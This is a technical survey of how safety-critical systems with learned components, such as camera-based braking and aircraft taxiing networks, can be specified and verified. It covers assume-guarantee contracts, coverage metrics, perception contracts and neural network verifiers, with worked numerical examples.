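Still, better components often make a better system. Zhang and colleagues found that improved vision raised the overall scores of all three driving systems, by 5.4, 7.4 and 10.9 points on a standard benchmark. For one driving system, the gain ranged from 6.6 to 12.1 points depending on which vision model the system imitated. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) assumes, for the sake of analysis, that improving one module never makes the others worse. That assumption may be reasonable when searching for a good combination, but a safety case would need evidence that it holds for the particular system.

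Isolation is therefore often partial rather than absent, and good design can restore much of it. A proof that the car's fixed braking logic works within the contract still holds for any new camera model that meets the contract. There is no such guarantee for a braking network trained on the old model's outputs. Wu and colleagues suggest tightening the interfaces between learned models too, for example by adjusting a model's outputs so that predictions reported with 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten.

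### Small changes

When a programmer edits ten lines of a conventional program, the other lines stay the same, and many of the proofs about them remain valid. Retraining a neural network doesn't preserve parts of it in this way. The training algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, normally changing almost all of them a little each time. If the team adds fifty images of cyclists and retrains the camera model, a reviewer comparing the old and new versions will find millions of tiny differences and no indication of which ones matter.

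Under aviation's rules for software tools, Zietsman explains, engineers who change an approved tool must have it approved again, but they can limit the work by analysing which parts of the earlier approval the change affects. The weights of a retrained network, on their own, give engineers little basis for such an analysis. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a network retrained on data from service as a new model that replaces the old one.

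Engineers can limit the change by freezing most of the weights and training only the last layers, but the output for any image may still change.

Testing small changes one at a time isn't enough either. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) studied a system for detecting fake medical images that proposes changes to itself and keeps those that pass a check. In one run, it accepted seven changes together, each safe on its own. The system had been better at recognising fake images than real ones, but afterwards it recognised 94% of real images and only 72% of fake ones. Ten more rounds of changes didn't restore the earlier balance.

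*Don't Train It, Write It* offers the best counterexample. Its agent adds modules to a model instead of retraining it, and each module is meant to act only on particular tasks. Together, the modules raised the scores of two small language models on a set of hard reasoning problems by about 21 and 23 points, with no measurable side effects elsewhere. Side effects were predicted from how much each module changed the model's output on unrelated text. During development, however, one module became active at every line break and disabled another. The agent may now add a module only if combining it with those already chosen changes none of their answers on a set of practice problems. This is close to the local re-checking that engineers want, although it relies on tests, not on a proof that the modules can't interfere with each other.

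With ordinary retraining, the assumption fails mainly because re-checking takes so much work. The team can check the new camera model as thoroughly as the old one, and computers can repeat the stored tests overnight. But the team has to re-check the whole component after every change, and any evidence that required human judgement or new driving data is laborious to replace. Some methods of re-checking take less work, but they have to compare what the two networks do, because comparing their weights reveals so little.

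### Coverage

Code coverage helps show which cases have been tested in a conventional program, because the program's branches correspond to cases. A typical image network has no separate branches for pedestrians and signposts. It runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, with different numbers, so running all of its code doesn't show which cases have been tested. *DeepXplore* (2017) reported results for 15 networks for recognising digits, photographs and malicious software, and for steering cars. Ten random inputs were enough to run every line of code in all of them.

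*DeepXplore* proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines several numbers into one output. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test in T) / (number of neurons).

The same ten inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons, and at most 1.5% in the networks for photographs. *DeepXplore* also found that two images of the same digit activated more of the same neurons than two images of different digits did. Neuron coverage therefore seemed to measure how many of a network's learned rules the tests had used.

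Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons, in which the same input covers four neurons (67%) at a threshold of 0 but only one (17%) at a threshold of 0.75. Full coverage can also be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron, and reports faulty behaviour that went undetected even after coverage reached 100%.

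Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage helps find faults. They took two standard methods for altering an image slightly so that a network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They produced 2,095 sets of tests with eight networks, including two that steer a car. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive relation between coverage and the number of faults found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. They warn against making coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't conclude that the measure is useless.

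*DeepXplore* found thousands of errors with a method that raised coverage while also searching for inputs on which similar networks disagree. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage in such work more likely come from the deliberate search for errors. Coverage doesn't seem to help much with repairing networks either. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which Yan and colleagues retrained networks on tests chosen to increase coverage and found that the networks' quality did not rise with coverage.

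*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that a newer measure, Neural Coverage, also has problems. It is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. If the team adds two tests that produce +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5, so more testing has lowered the coverage. The measure's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the tests changed the result by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a team can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

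Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers judge these measures. Most studies count only deliberately altered images as faults, although a car is more likely to encounter an ordinary image that its network gets wrong. A good coverage measure also needn't give the highest scores to the tests that find the most faults, since a set of only strange cases may find many faults and still leave normal driving untested.

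Line coverage fails in principle for these networks because their lines of code don't correspond to separate cases. The evidence against neuron coverage is only experimental, so a better measure may exist. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that research on ordinary programs has also cast doubt on whether conventional coverage predicts how many faults a set of tests will find. But a programmer can use an uncovered line to decide where to look next. An inactive neuron is less useful for this because it rarely corresponds to an identifiable situation on the road.

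### The conventional parts of a learned system

Most of a system that contains a network is still ordinary software. Sculley and colleagues estimate that at least 95% of the code in a mature system may only move data in and out of the machine learning code. Mistakes in this ordinary code can do just as much damage. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Engineers can find such code with the usual reviews, tests and proofs.

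The program that runs the network is also conventional software. Agogino and colleagues distinguish the trained model from its executable form, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. Converting one into the other resembles compiling a program, with a clear specification that both versions should give the same answers within a stated rounding error. The trained model can serve as the reference component for its executable version, even though nobody can specify what a pedestrian looks like.

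Data pipelines, the programs that collect and prepare a network's data, are harder to certify. Engineers can verify that a program resizes every image correctly. But Sculley and colleagues observe that while compilers can trace dependencies between pieces of code, comparable tools for data are much less common. In one of their examples, an input was logged incorrectly for a few days. A network trained on those records may learn something false even if every program that later uses them is correct.

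Dmitriev and colleagues considered three uses for their airport-sign network: reading signs aloud to a pilot, braking automatically at a "do not enter" sign, and guiding an aircraft without a pilot. For the first, where a mistake matters little, they concluded that a development process adapted to machine learning could meet every relevant objective of DO-178C. They used conventional reviews and tests, and regarded loading the software onto the aircraft's computer and connecting it to other programs as routine. For the other two uses, the standard also requires structural code coverage and verification of detailed low-level requirements, and they had no established way to provide either. Their tests, intended to demonstrate the method, included only 50 real images.

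Verified conventional software also rests on unproved assumptions, so demanding proof of everything would rule out seL4 as well as learned components. But seL4's developers can list their assumptions, and most of these concern things outside the verified code, which other engineers can examine separately. The main unproved assumption about the camera model is that it does its only job, recognising pedestrians.

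## Specifying a component that has not been built

A team can specify how far a camera model's estimate of a pedestrian's distance may be from the real distance, even though nobody can write down which images contain a pedestrian. This requirement doesn't mention pixels, so the team can agree on it before collecting any images. The team can then check the rest of the car before the camera model is built, by assuming that the model will meet the requirement.

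### Contracts and the substitution rule

Proving anything with contracts requires an exact definition. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023), which describes a tool for calculating with contracts, starts from behaviours. A behaviour is a record of everything that happens in one run. For the car, it includes the true distance, the reported distance, the speed and the braking command at every moment. A component is the set of behaviours possible with it in place. When engineers connect two components M and N, only the behaviours possible with both remain, so the combination is M ∩ N.

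A contract C = (A, G) consists of the set A of behaviours in which the assumption holds and the set G of behaviours in which the guarantee holds. Component M satisfies the contract if

M ∩ A ⊆ G.

A component M satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds whenever M runs and the assumption holds. Suppose the camera model's contract assumes daylight and guarantees that the reported distance is within 3 metres of the true one. A model satisfies this contract if its reported distance is never more than 3 metres off in daylight, whatever it reports at night.

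One contract can refine another, much as programs can. The refining contract assumes less and guarantees more (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2022, *Contract Composition for Dynamical Control Systems*). For example, a contract that guarantees an error of at most 2 metres by day and at dusk refines the one above. Any camera model that satisfies the stricter contract also satisfies the looser one.

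Composition turns the contracts of two connected components into one contract for the pair. Writing ¬A for the behaviours in which A fails, Incer and colleagues give it as

assumption: (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ (A₁ ∩ ¬G₁) ∪ (A₂ ∩ ¬G₂)

guarantee: (G₁ ∪ ¬A₁) ∩ (G₂ ∪ ¬A₂).

The guarantee means that each component does its job whenever its assumption holds. The last two terms of the assumption cover cases where a component breaks its contract, and Pacti removes them from the final result to keep it readable. Suppose the braking logic and the brakes assume an error of at most 3 metres and guarantee that the car stops in time. Composing their contract with the camera model's gives one that assumes daylight and guarantees that the car stops in time. The 3-metre limit is no longer an assumption because the camera model guarantees it.

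The substitution rule follows from these definitions. Let R be the rest of the car and S the set of safe behaviours. If

R ∩ M ⊆ S for every M that satisfies C,

then the team may put in any component that satisfies C, and the car will be safe. This is the conditional claim in exact form. The difficulty lies in the word "every", since infinitely many camera models satisfy the contract and most of them will never exist.

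One check covers every component that satisfies the contract. M satisfies C exactly when M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, so the set G ∪ ¬A contains every behaviour of every such component. If the car is safe with this largest possible component, it is safe with all the others. The largest component also includes every possible behaviour at night, when the contract guarantees nothing. The check therefore succeeds only if the rest of the car prevents those behaviours, for example by blocking the function from being switched on in the dark, or stays safe despite them.

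### A car that needs 25 metres to stop

Suppose the car travels at 15 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop, and starts braking when the reported distance falls to a fixed threshold. Using a stub that reports exact distances, the team sets the threshold at 26 metres, and the car stops with a metre to spare.

The camera model, once built, sometimes reports distances up to 3 metres too long. When it reports 26 metres, the obstacle may be only 23 metres away, and the car hits it even though the braking logic has not changed since it passed its test.

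If the team had used the contract instead of the stub, it would have found that the threshold must be at least 28 metres. The car needs 25 metres, and under the contract the true distance may be up to 3 metres shorter than the reported distance.

| Component | Threshold | True distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stub | 26 m | 26 m | Stops with 1 m to spare |
| Camera model, 3 m too long | 26 m | 23 m | Hits the obstacle |
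| Camera model, 3 m too long | 28 m | 25 m | Stops just in time |
| Camera model, 3 m too short | 28 m | 31 m | Stops with 6 m to spare |

The threshold of 28 metres works for every camera model within the limit, including those nobody has trained yet, but the car sometimes brakes 6 metres earlier than necessary. A limit of 1 metre would reduce that to 2 metres but make the camera model harder to build.

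The exact stub also satisfies the contract, but the substitution rule requires the system to be safe with every component that does, and the exact stub is the easiest of these to be safe with. A stub that adds 3 metres to every distance would have been a much better test, because it would have exposed the fault before anyone had a camera model. The worst error is easy to guess here because a longer reading always means later braking. In other systems, the harm depends on when the error occurs and what the controller does next, so the team has to analyse the whole contract.

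The same calculation works backwards. If the threshold is fixed at 28 metres, the camera model may overestimate by at most 3 metres. Incer and colleagues call this operation the quotient. It takes a contract C for the whole system and a contract C′ for the part that exists, and gives the loosest contract for the missing part that still makes the system satisfy C. Pacti computes quotients for contracts written as linear inequalities, like those in this example.

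### Attaching evidence to contracts

A contract for a learned component will rarely hold without exception, so a team also needs to know how often it holds and how that affects the whole system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines different kinds of evidence for this purpose. The user specifies the possible conditions, such as the weather and the width of the car ahead, and how likely each is. Each piece of evidence supplies two numbers. The first, p, is a lower limit on the probability that the contract holds in a run under randomly chosen conditions. The second, c, is the confidence in that limit. A method with 99.9% confidence gives a correct limit at least 999 times out of 1,000.

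The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

- A proof. If Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts it, then p is 1.
- Tests. The tool runs simulations, counts how many satisfy the contract and computes p from the count.
- An assumption. The user simply enters p and c, perhaps from a manufacturer's data sheet.

Vin and colleagues allow assumptions partly so that users can complete the structure of an argument before deciding how to obtain the evidence. Such an assumption is a stub inside the safety case, and the finished case labels it "Assumed" so that a reviewer can see which evidence is still missing.

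To combine two contracts, the tool uses the rule

p = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The first contract fails with a probability of at most 1 − p₁ and the second with at most 1 − p₂. In the worst case the two never fail in the same run, so the probability that either fails is at most (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂). This bound holds whether or not the failures are related. The confidence in the combined result is c₁ × c₂ if the two pieces of evidence were independent.

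#### The braking case

Vin and colleagues tried the tool on a simplified emergency-braking system that has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. The system measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer is supposed to guarantee an error of at most 10 centimetres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide. The laser's manufacturer is supposed to guarantee the same accuracy when there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee.

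If two of three readings are within 10 centimetres of the truth, the median is too, whatever the third one is. So when the car ahead is wide and the weather is dry, the perception system is accurate even if the camera's reading is wrong. Vin and colleagues' proof of this covered 35% of the conditions, and they spent all eight hours of simulation on the other 65%. For comparison, they also spent eight hours testing in all conditions without using the manufacturers' guarantees.

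| | Tests in all conditions | Proof for 35%, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs that passed | 3,374 | 3,446 |
| Simulated runs that failed | 220 | 197 |
| Runs counted as passed because of the proof | 0 | 1,876 |
| Perception contract holds | at least 92.55% | at least 95.59% |
| Brakes slow the car as specified (assumed) | at least 99% | at least 99% |
| Car keeps its distance | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% |

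The last row follows from the rule because 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%. The perception and brake figures each have 99.9% confidence, so the result has 99.8% confidence. Fifteen minutes of simulation with the proof gave a better limit than eight hours without it.

The 94.59% figure is far too low for a real car, and more simulation would not have raised it much above 95%, because the perception contract failed in about 5% of the simulated runs outside the guaranteed conditions. However, a contract failure needn't mean a collision, since a single reading that is 11 centimetres wrong breaks the contract, but the car may still keep its distance. The result also applies only at speeds of up to 5.4 metres per second.

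The camera was also a stand-in. Vin and colleagues simulated it by adding a small random error to the true distance, without using a neural network. They also assumed the manufacturers' guarantees. The study therefore shows how to organise the evidence for a system whose learned component doesn't exist yet, but someone would still have to supply evidence about a real camera model.

#### The drone case

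In the other case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind. It has to keep at least a metre away from the wall and the floor, and move closer to each when it is far enough away. It estimates its position by satellite navigation, which is accurate to within 30 centimetres when reception is good, and with a camera that tracks features on the ground, which is equally accurate when the wind is light. Vin and colleagues again used proofs for the scenes where these and the other guaranteed conditions held, 53% of the total, and simulated the rest.

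After eight hours, proofs and tests together showed that the drone meets its requirement in at least 99.81% of runs, compared with 99.61% from tests alone, both at 99.9% confidence. No simulated run failed in either analysis, so the difference comes entirely from the number of runs that counted as passed, which was 3,718 with the proofs and 1,752 without them.

Writing the proofs for the braking system by hand took a long time. For the drone, the AI system Claude Code wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. Using AI-written proofs does not weaken the logical guarantee, because the tool generates the statements to prove and Lean checks every proof. A person still has to judge whether the contracts express the right requirements.

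#### The cost of combining many parts

Limits that look strong for one part become weak when combined across many. Suppose a car has ten parts, and the team has shown for each that its contract holds in at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence. Each part may break its contract in up to 1% of runs, so the team can conclude only that all ten contracts hold together in at least 90% of runs. The confidence falls to 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%.

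The rule's bound is not too pessimistic here. Even if the parts failed independently, the probability that all ten contracts hold would be only 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. To reach 99% for the car, the team needs 99.9% for every part. A proved part adds nothing to the total failure probability, so if the team can prove the contracts of the nine conventional parts, the learned component can use the whole allowance for failures.

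Tests of the complete car avoid this loss because they give one limit for the whole car. But if the team changes a part, those tests no longer describe the car. With separate contracts, as Sharf and colleagues point out, engineers need to verify only the parts they have updated.

### Deriving the requirement from the rest of the system

In the 25-metre example, simple algebra was enough to find the camera model's contract. For a system that steers as well as brakes, engineers may not know which errors are dangerous. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed contracts for a car that has to stop at red lights. One contract required the car to stop within three seconds if the network reports a red light, and another described when the network reports the right colour. They noted that finding suitable contracts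 is usually difficult manual work.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues later automated part of this work in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They examined an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses an image from an onboard camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A conventional controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

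The study divides the system into the part that engineers can model exactly, which is the controller and the movement of the aircraft, and the part they can't, which is the camera and the network. It then uses this rule:

- If the first part is safe whenever assumption A holds,
- and the second part always makes A hold,
- then the complete system is safe.

To find A, a program analyzes the first part on its own and lets the network's estimates take any value. It finds every sequence of events that ends with the aircraft off the taxiway or turned too far, and excludes the sequences of estimates that lead there. The remaining sequences of estimates make up the weakest assumption, which restricts the network only as much as safety requires.

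For this to work, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into bands. In the simplest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and points left, straight ahead or right, which gives nine combinations. The system was safe with perfect estimates but not with arbitrary ones, so its safety depends on the network's estimates meeting some condition, which the generated assumption specifies.

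Take an aircraft on the right of the taxiway that also points right. It must turn left immediately, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning right would exceed the permitted angle. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- in the centre, pointing right
- on the right, pointing straight ahead
- on the right, pointing right.

All three are safe, though only the last is correct. The network may be wrong about the position or the angle as long as the controller still turns left. The other six estimates are dangerous, including "on the right, pointing left", even though its position is correct. An ordinary accuracy score would treat the two harmless mistakes like the dangerous ones.

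The generated assumptions were much smaller than the models of the controller and aircraft. For the nine combinations, the model had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With much finer bands, which gave the network 303 possible outputs, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. That calculation took 82 seconds.

Safety also depends on the second line of the rule, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal proof of it infeasible because the network is too large and nobody can mathematically describe every image the camera might take. They suggest testing and training networks against the derived requirement instead, or checking the estimates during operation and stopping the aircraft when they violate it. The aircraft doesn't know its true position, so the check can't compare the estimates with it and has to use a stricter version of the assumption. In their model, the check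 kept the aircraft safe, but the probability of a violation approached 1 as the aircraft taxied longer. This probability rose much more slowly with the more accurate of two networks.

### Using measured errors instead of a guarantee

If a network can't satisfy a contract all the time, the contract alone doesn't tell the team how dangerous the system is. To estimate this, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a stand-in that makes random mistakes at measured rates. They ran the network on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it gave each answer. The results for the angle were:

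| True direction | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The stand-in picks its answers with these probabilities. For an aircraft that points right, it answers "right" 51.6% of the time, "straight" 37.7% and "left" 10.7%. A similar table covers the aircraft's position. Both tables are small however large the network is, so a standard program for analysing random processes can compute the probability of an accident over many steps. One calculation for 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second.

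The tables also show how far this network is from the derived requirement. Suppose the aircraft is at the far right and points right, so that it has to turn left. The network places it somewhere to the right of the centre in 76% of such cases and in the centre in 24%. In the first case, the controller turns left if the estimated direction is right or straight, and in the second only if it is right. If errors in position and direction are independent, as the model assumes, the probability of turning left is

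0.76 × (0.516 + 0.377) + 0.24 × 0.516 ≈ 0.80.

An aircraft in this position would leave the taxiway or turn too far at the next step one time in five. It may seldom be in this position, since it starts in the centre pointing straight ahead, and the calculation for the whole system takes this into account.

Because the measured rates are estimates, Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to compute how much uncertainty this adds to the result. That calculation was much slower and could not get beyond four steps within two hours. It also treated mistakes that never occurred in the data as impossible. For example, the network never mistook "left" for "right" in 2,101 images, but it might do so in a larger sample.

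The method also assumes that the images are representative of those the aircraft will encounter. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the angle correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. The paper then calculates the worst-case probability of an accident over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that starts in the centre and points straight ahead at least 90% of the time.

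| Light in the two periods | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Images mixed together | 30.7% |

The result for the mixed images is about ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and far too optimistic for a dark one. Someone who saw only that figure might reject the system or try to improve the network in general. The separate figures suggest limiting the operational design domain to good light, although even 3% is far too high for an airliner.

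Watson and colleagues also give a rule for long journeys through changing conditions. If the probability of an accident is at most ε in each period, whatever the conditions, then the probability over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The rule holds only if each period leaves the aircraft in a state from which the limit for the next one holds. Risks add up over time much as they do over parts, so a limit of 1% per period gives a limit of about 63% over a hundred periods.

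### Perception contracts

The weakest assumption comes only from the rest of the system and the measured error rates only from the network, but *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) combines the two sources. It recommends first designing the system as if perception were perfect and proving an invariant, a statement that remains true at every step, such as "the car is inside its lane and can stay there". A perception contract is then a set of pairs, each a true value and an estimate, for which the invariant still holds when the controller acts on the estimate.

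*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives a compact definition. Let h(x, e) be the network's output when the system is in state x and the environment is in condition e. A perception contract M assigns a set of permitted outputs M(x) to every state x that satisfies the invariant, so that

- h(x, e) is in M(x) for every condition e in the chosen environment, and
- the system still satisfies the invariant after acting on any output in M(x).

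If no set M(x) meets both conditions, the team has to improve the network, change the controller or restrict the environment. Li, Ji and colleagues restrict the environment for an aircraft landing system, using a related kind of contract to find the operational design domain in which the system remains stable.

The permitted error can depend on the state. As Astorga and colleagues explain, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one at the edge. For the braking car, the permitted error depends on the distance to the obstacle. With a threshold of 28 metres, the car has to brake once the obstacle is 25 metres away, so the camera model must not report more than 28 at that point. When the obstacle is 60 metres away, the model could report 90 without causing a crash. A fixed limit of 3 metres at every distance is therefore stricter than safety requires. Allowing larger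 errors at long range is useful because distance estimates from cameras tend to be worst for distant objects.

Such contracts are hard to write by hand, so Astorga and colleagues generate them from images with known true values. A learning program proposes a logical formula that includes all the pairs the network produced on those images. A verification program then checks whether every pair the formula allows preserves the invariant. If it finds one that doesn't, the learning program proposes a new formula that excludes that pair, and the process repeats.

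Astorga and colleagues tested their method on an electric vehicle that follows its lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, both with existing neural networks for vision. They report that the method found contracts for both systems, and that the contracts held up well on new images from monitored runs. They too rule out a formal proof that a network will always satisfy such a contract, and rely on tests instead.

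Checking the estimates against a contract can still reveal more than watching the vehicle. Suppose a car on a dry road misjudges its position and recovers. The drive looks safe to an observer, but the same mistake might have been fatal at a higher speed or on a wet road. If the contract also covers those conditions, checking the estimate against it will show that the estimate was unacceptable.

The controller can also use the contract directly. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), a learned function takes the network's output and returns a limit on how wrong that output may be. The braking car could subtract this limit from every reading and brake when the result reaches 25 metres. If the limit is 1 metre for a clear image and 3 metres for a blurred one, the car brakes at readings of 26 and 28 metres respectively. It therefore does not have to allow for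 the worst images every time it brakes. But the limit also comes from a learned component, so it needs its own evidence.

### Missing and circular assumptions

A contract can only help with the problems its writers thought of. The camera model's contract limits the error in the distances it reports, but if the model misses a pedestrian completely, it reports no distance and the limit doesn't apply. Requiring the car to stop in time also doesn't prevent ghost braking, where the car brakes for obstacles that aren't there. A camera model that always reports an obstacle one metre ahead would satisfy both this requirement and the 3-metre limit on overestimates, but the car would never move.

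Timing is also easy to forget. The threshold of 28 metres is correct only if the car measures the distance continuously. If the camera takes ten images per second and the car is moving at 15 metres per second, the car travels 1.5 metres between images. It might receive a reading just above 28 metres when the obstacle is 25 metres away, and be only 23.5 metres away by the next image. The threshold therefore has to be 29.5 metres. Attempting a formal proof would reveal this mistake if the model of the car included separate images. If the model treated measurement as continuous, the proof would succeed even though the car would still crash.

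Contracts can also be circular, like the argument about the engine controller and the thrust reverser. The camera model might guarantee its accuracy only if the car brakes gently, while the braking logic guarantees gentle braking only if the estimates are accurate. Pacti avoids this problem by rejecting any combination of two contracts in which each component makes assumptions about an input the other supplies.

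That would exclude most control systems, since a controller and the machine it controls always influence each other. Sharf and colleagues solve this much as Rushby did, by letting an assumption about the present depend only on earlier outputs. Their method can check networks of components with such loops, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of components. But the method requires linear constraints, which suit distances and speeds better than camera images.

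### Shared errors and the gap between simulation and road

ScenicProver multiplies confidences, assuming that all pieces of evidence are independent. Statistical dependence matters less than it seems. If ten parts each had 99.9% confidence and their evidence were dependent in the worst possible way, the chance that at least one limit is wrong would be at most ten times 0.1%, or 1%. The combined confidence would therefore be at least 99.0%, almost the same as with multiplication.

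Errors that the pieces of evidence share are much more serious. Suppose a team tests both the camera model and the laser in the same simulator, and the simulator makes rain look thinner than it is. Both sets of results will be too good, and running more tests will make the team more confident in the wrong figures, because the statistical confidence accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the simulator.

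Vin and colleagues state that their test results are sound for the simulated system and leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. The results also depend on how the conditions are described, not only on the quality of the simulator. In the braking case, Vin and colleagues specified that wide cars in dry weather made up 35% of the conditions. If the share were only 10% in a rainy region, and nothing else changed, the lower limit for the whole car would fall from 94.59% to about 93%.

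TaxiNet has the same weakness, because Boeing's network learned from flight simulator images. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu suggests treating an analysis based on unrepresentative images as an average case, in which the system should at least be safe. An analysis that allows arbitrary estimates doesn't depend on which images are typical, but it still depends on a model of how the aircraft moves. Astorga and colleagues likewise require that their model of the environment include everything the real environment can do. If that model leaves out icy roads, the car may need more than 25 metres to stop on ice, even if the camera model is never wrong.

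## Proving properties of a trained network

Nobody can prove that a camera model recognises every pedestrian. But once training ends, a network is a fixed formula with known weights, and a program called a verifier can prove narrower statements about it. They have the form

for every input x in X, the output f(x) lies in Y,

where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. This is a contract for a single component, with X as the assumption and Y as the guarantee. If the team trained a small network to replace the braking logic, X could be every combination of speed and distance at which the car must brake, and Y the single output "brake". No number of tests could cover all these combinations. The proof would apply to one set of weights only, so after retraining the team would have to repeat it or find parts it could reuse.

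A verifier reports that the property holds, reports a counterexample (an input in X with an output outside Y), or returns no definite answer. It is sound if the property is true whenever it reports a proof. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of one verifier, PyRAT, as sound and complete for a common class of networks. An incomplete verifier can still be useful, because leaving a property undecided doesn't mislead anyone about whether it holds.

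### Bounds, cases and exact solvers

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the team wants to prove that the output is at most 1.5. Only one of the two differences can be positive, so the output is the distance between the inputs, and its true maximum is 1.

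The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same goes for x₂ − x₁, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, a bound too loose to prove the property. The result still meets the soundness condition in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019), because the intervals contain every value that can occur. The output interval also includes impossible values such as 2, which would require each input to exceed the other by 1.

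Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of how quantities depend on each other. Write d for x₁ − x₂. As long as d is between −1 and 1, ReLU(d) is never above the straight line (d + 1)/2, and ReLU(−d) is never above (−d + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

(d + 1)/2 + (−d + 1)/2 = 1,

so the output is at most 1, which proves the property. Zonotopes, another common method, preserve such dependencies by writing every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns.

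Splitting the inputs into two cases also proves that the output is at most 1. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first is 0 and the second is at most 1. Every input falls under one of these cases.

For this network, linear bounds make splitting unnecessary, but for many others they are too loose. Suppose the output is ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.5), which rises with d until it reaches 0.5 and then stays there, and the team wants to prove that it never exceeds 0.6. Intervals give at most 1. A linear bound needs a line above ReLU(d), as before, and a line below ReLU(d − 0.5). That lower line can be a(d − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. The best choice is 0.5, which gives

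(d + 1)/2 − 0.5(d − 0.5) = 0.75.

This bound is still too high. But if the verifier splits on the sign of d, the proof succeeds. When d is negative, ReLU(d) is 0 and the output can't be positive. When d is positive, ReLU(d) equals d, and a lower line of slope 1 gives a bound of d − (d − 0.5) = 0.5.

Branch and bound repeats this procedure automatically. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose, it splits on the sign of one ReLU's input and computes a new bound for each case. It drops a case as soon as the bound is good enough. Once it has fixed every sign, the network is a linear formula, and a standard program can find its exact maximum, so the method is complete for ReLU networks. A network with 300 ReLUs could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, although good bounds eliminate most of them early. The problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026)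 point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

An exact solver takes the whole problem at once. Mixed-integer linear programming, for example, describes a ReLU with input z and output y by adding a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the conditions are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

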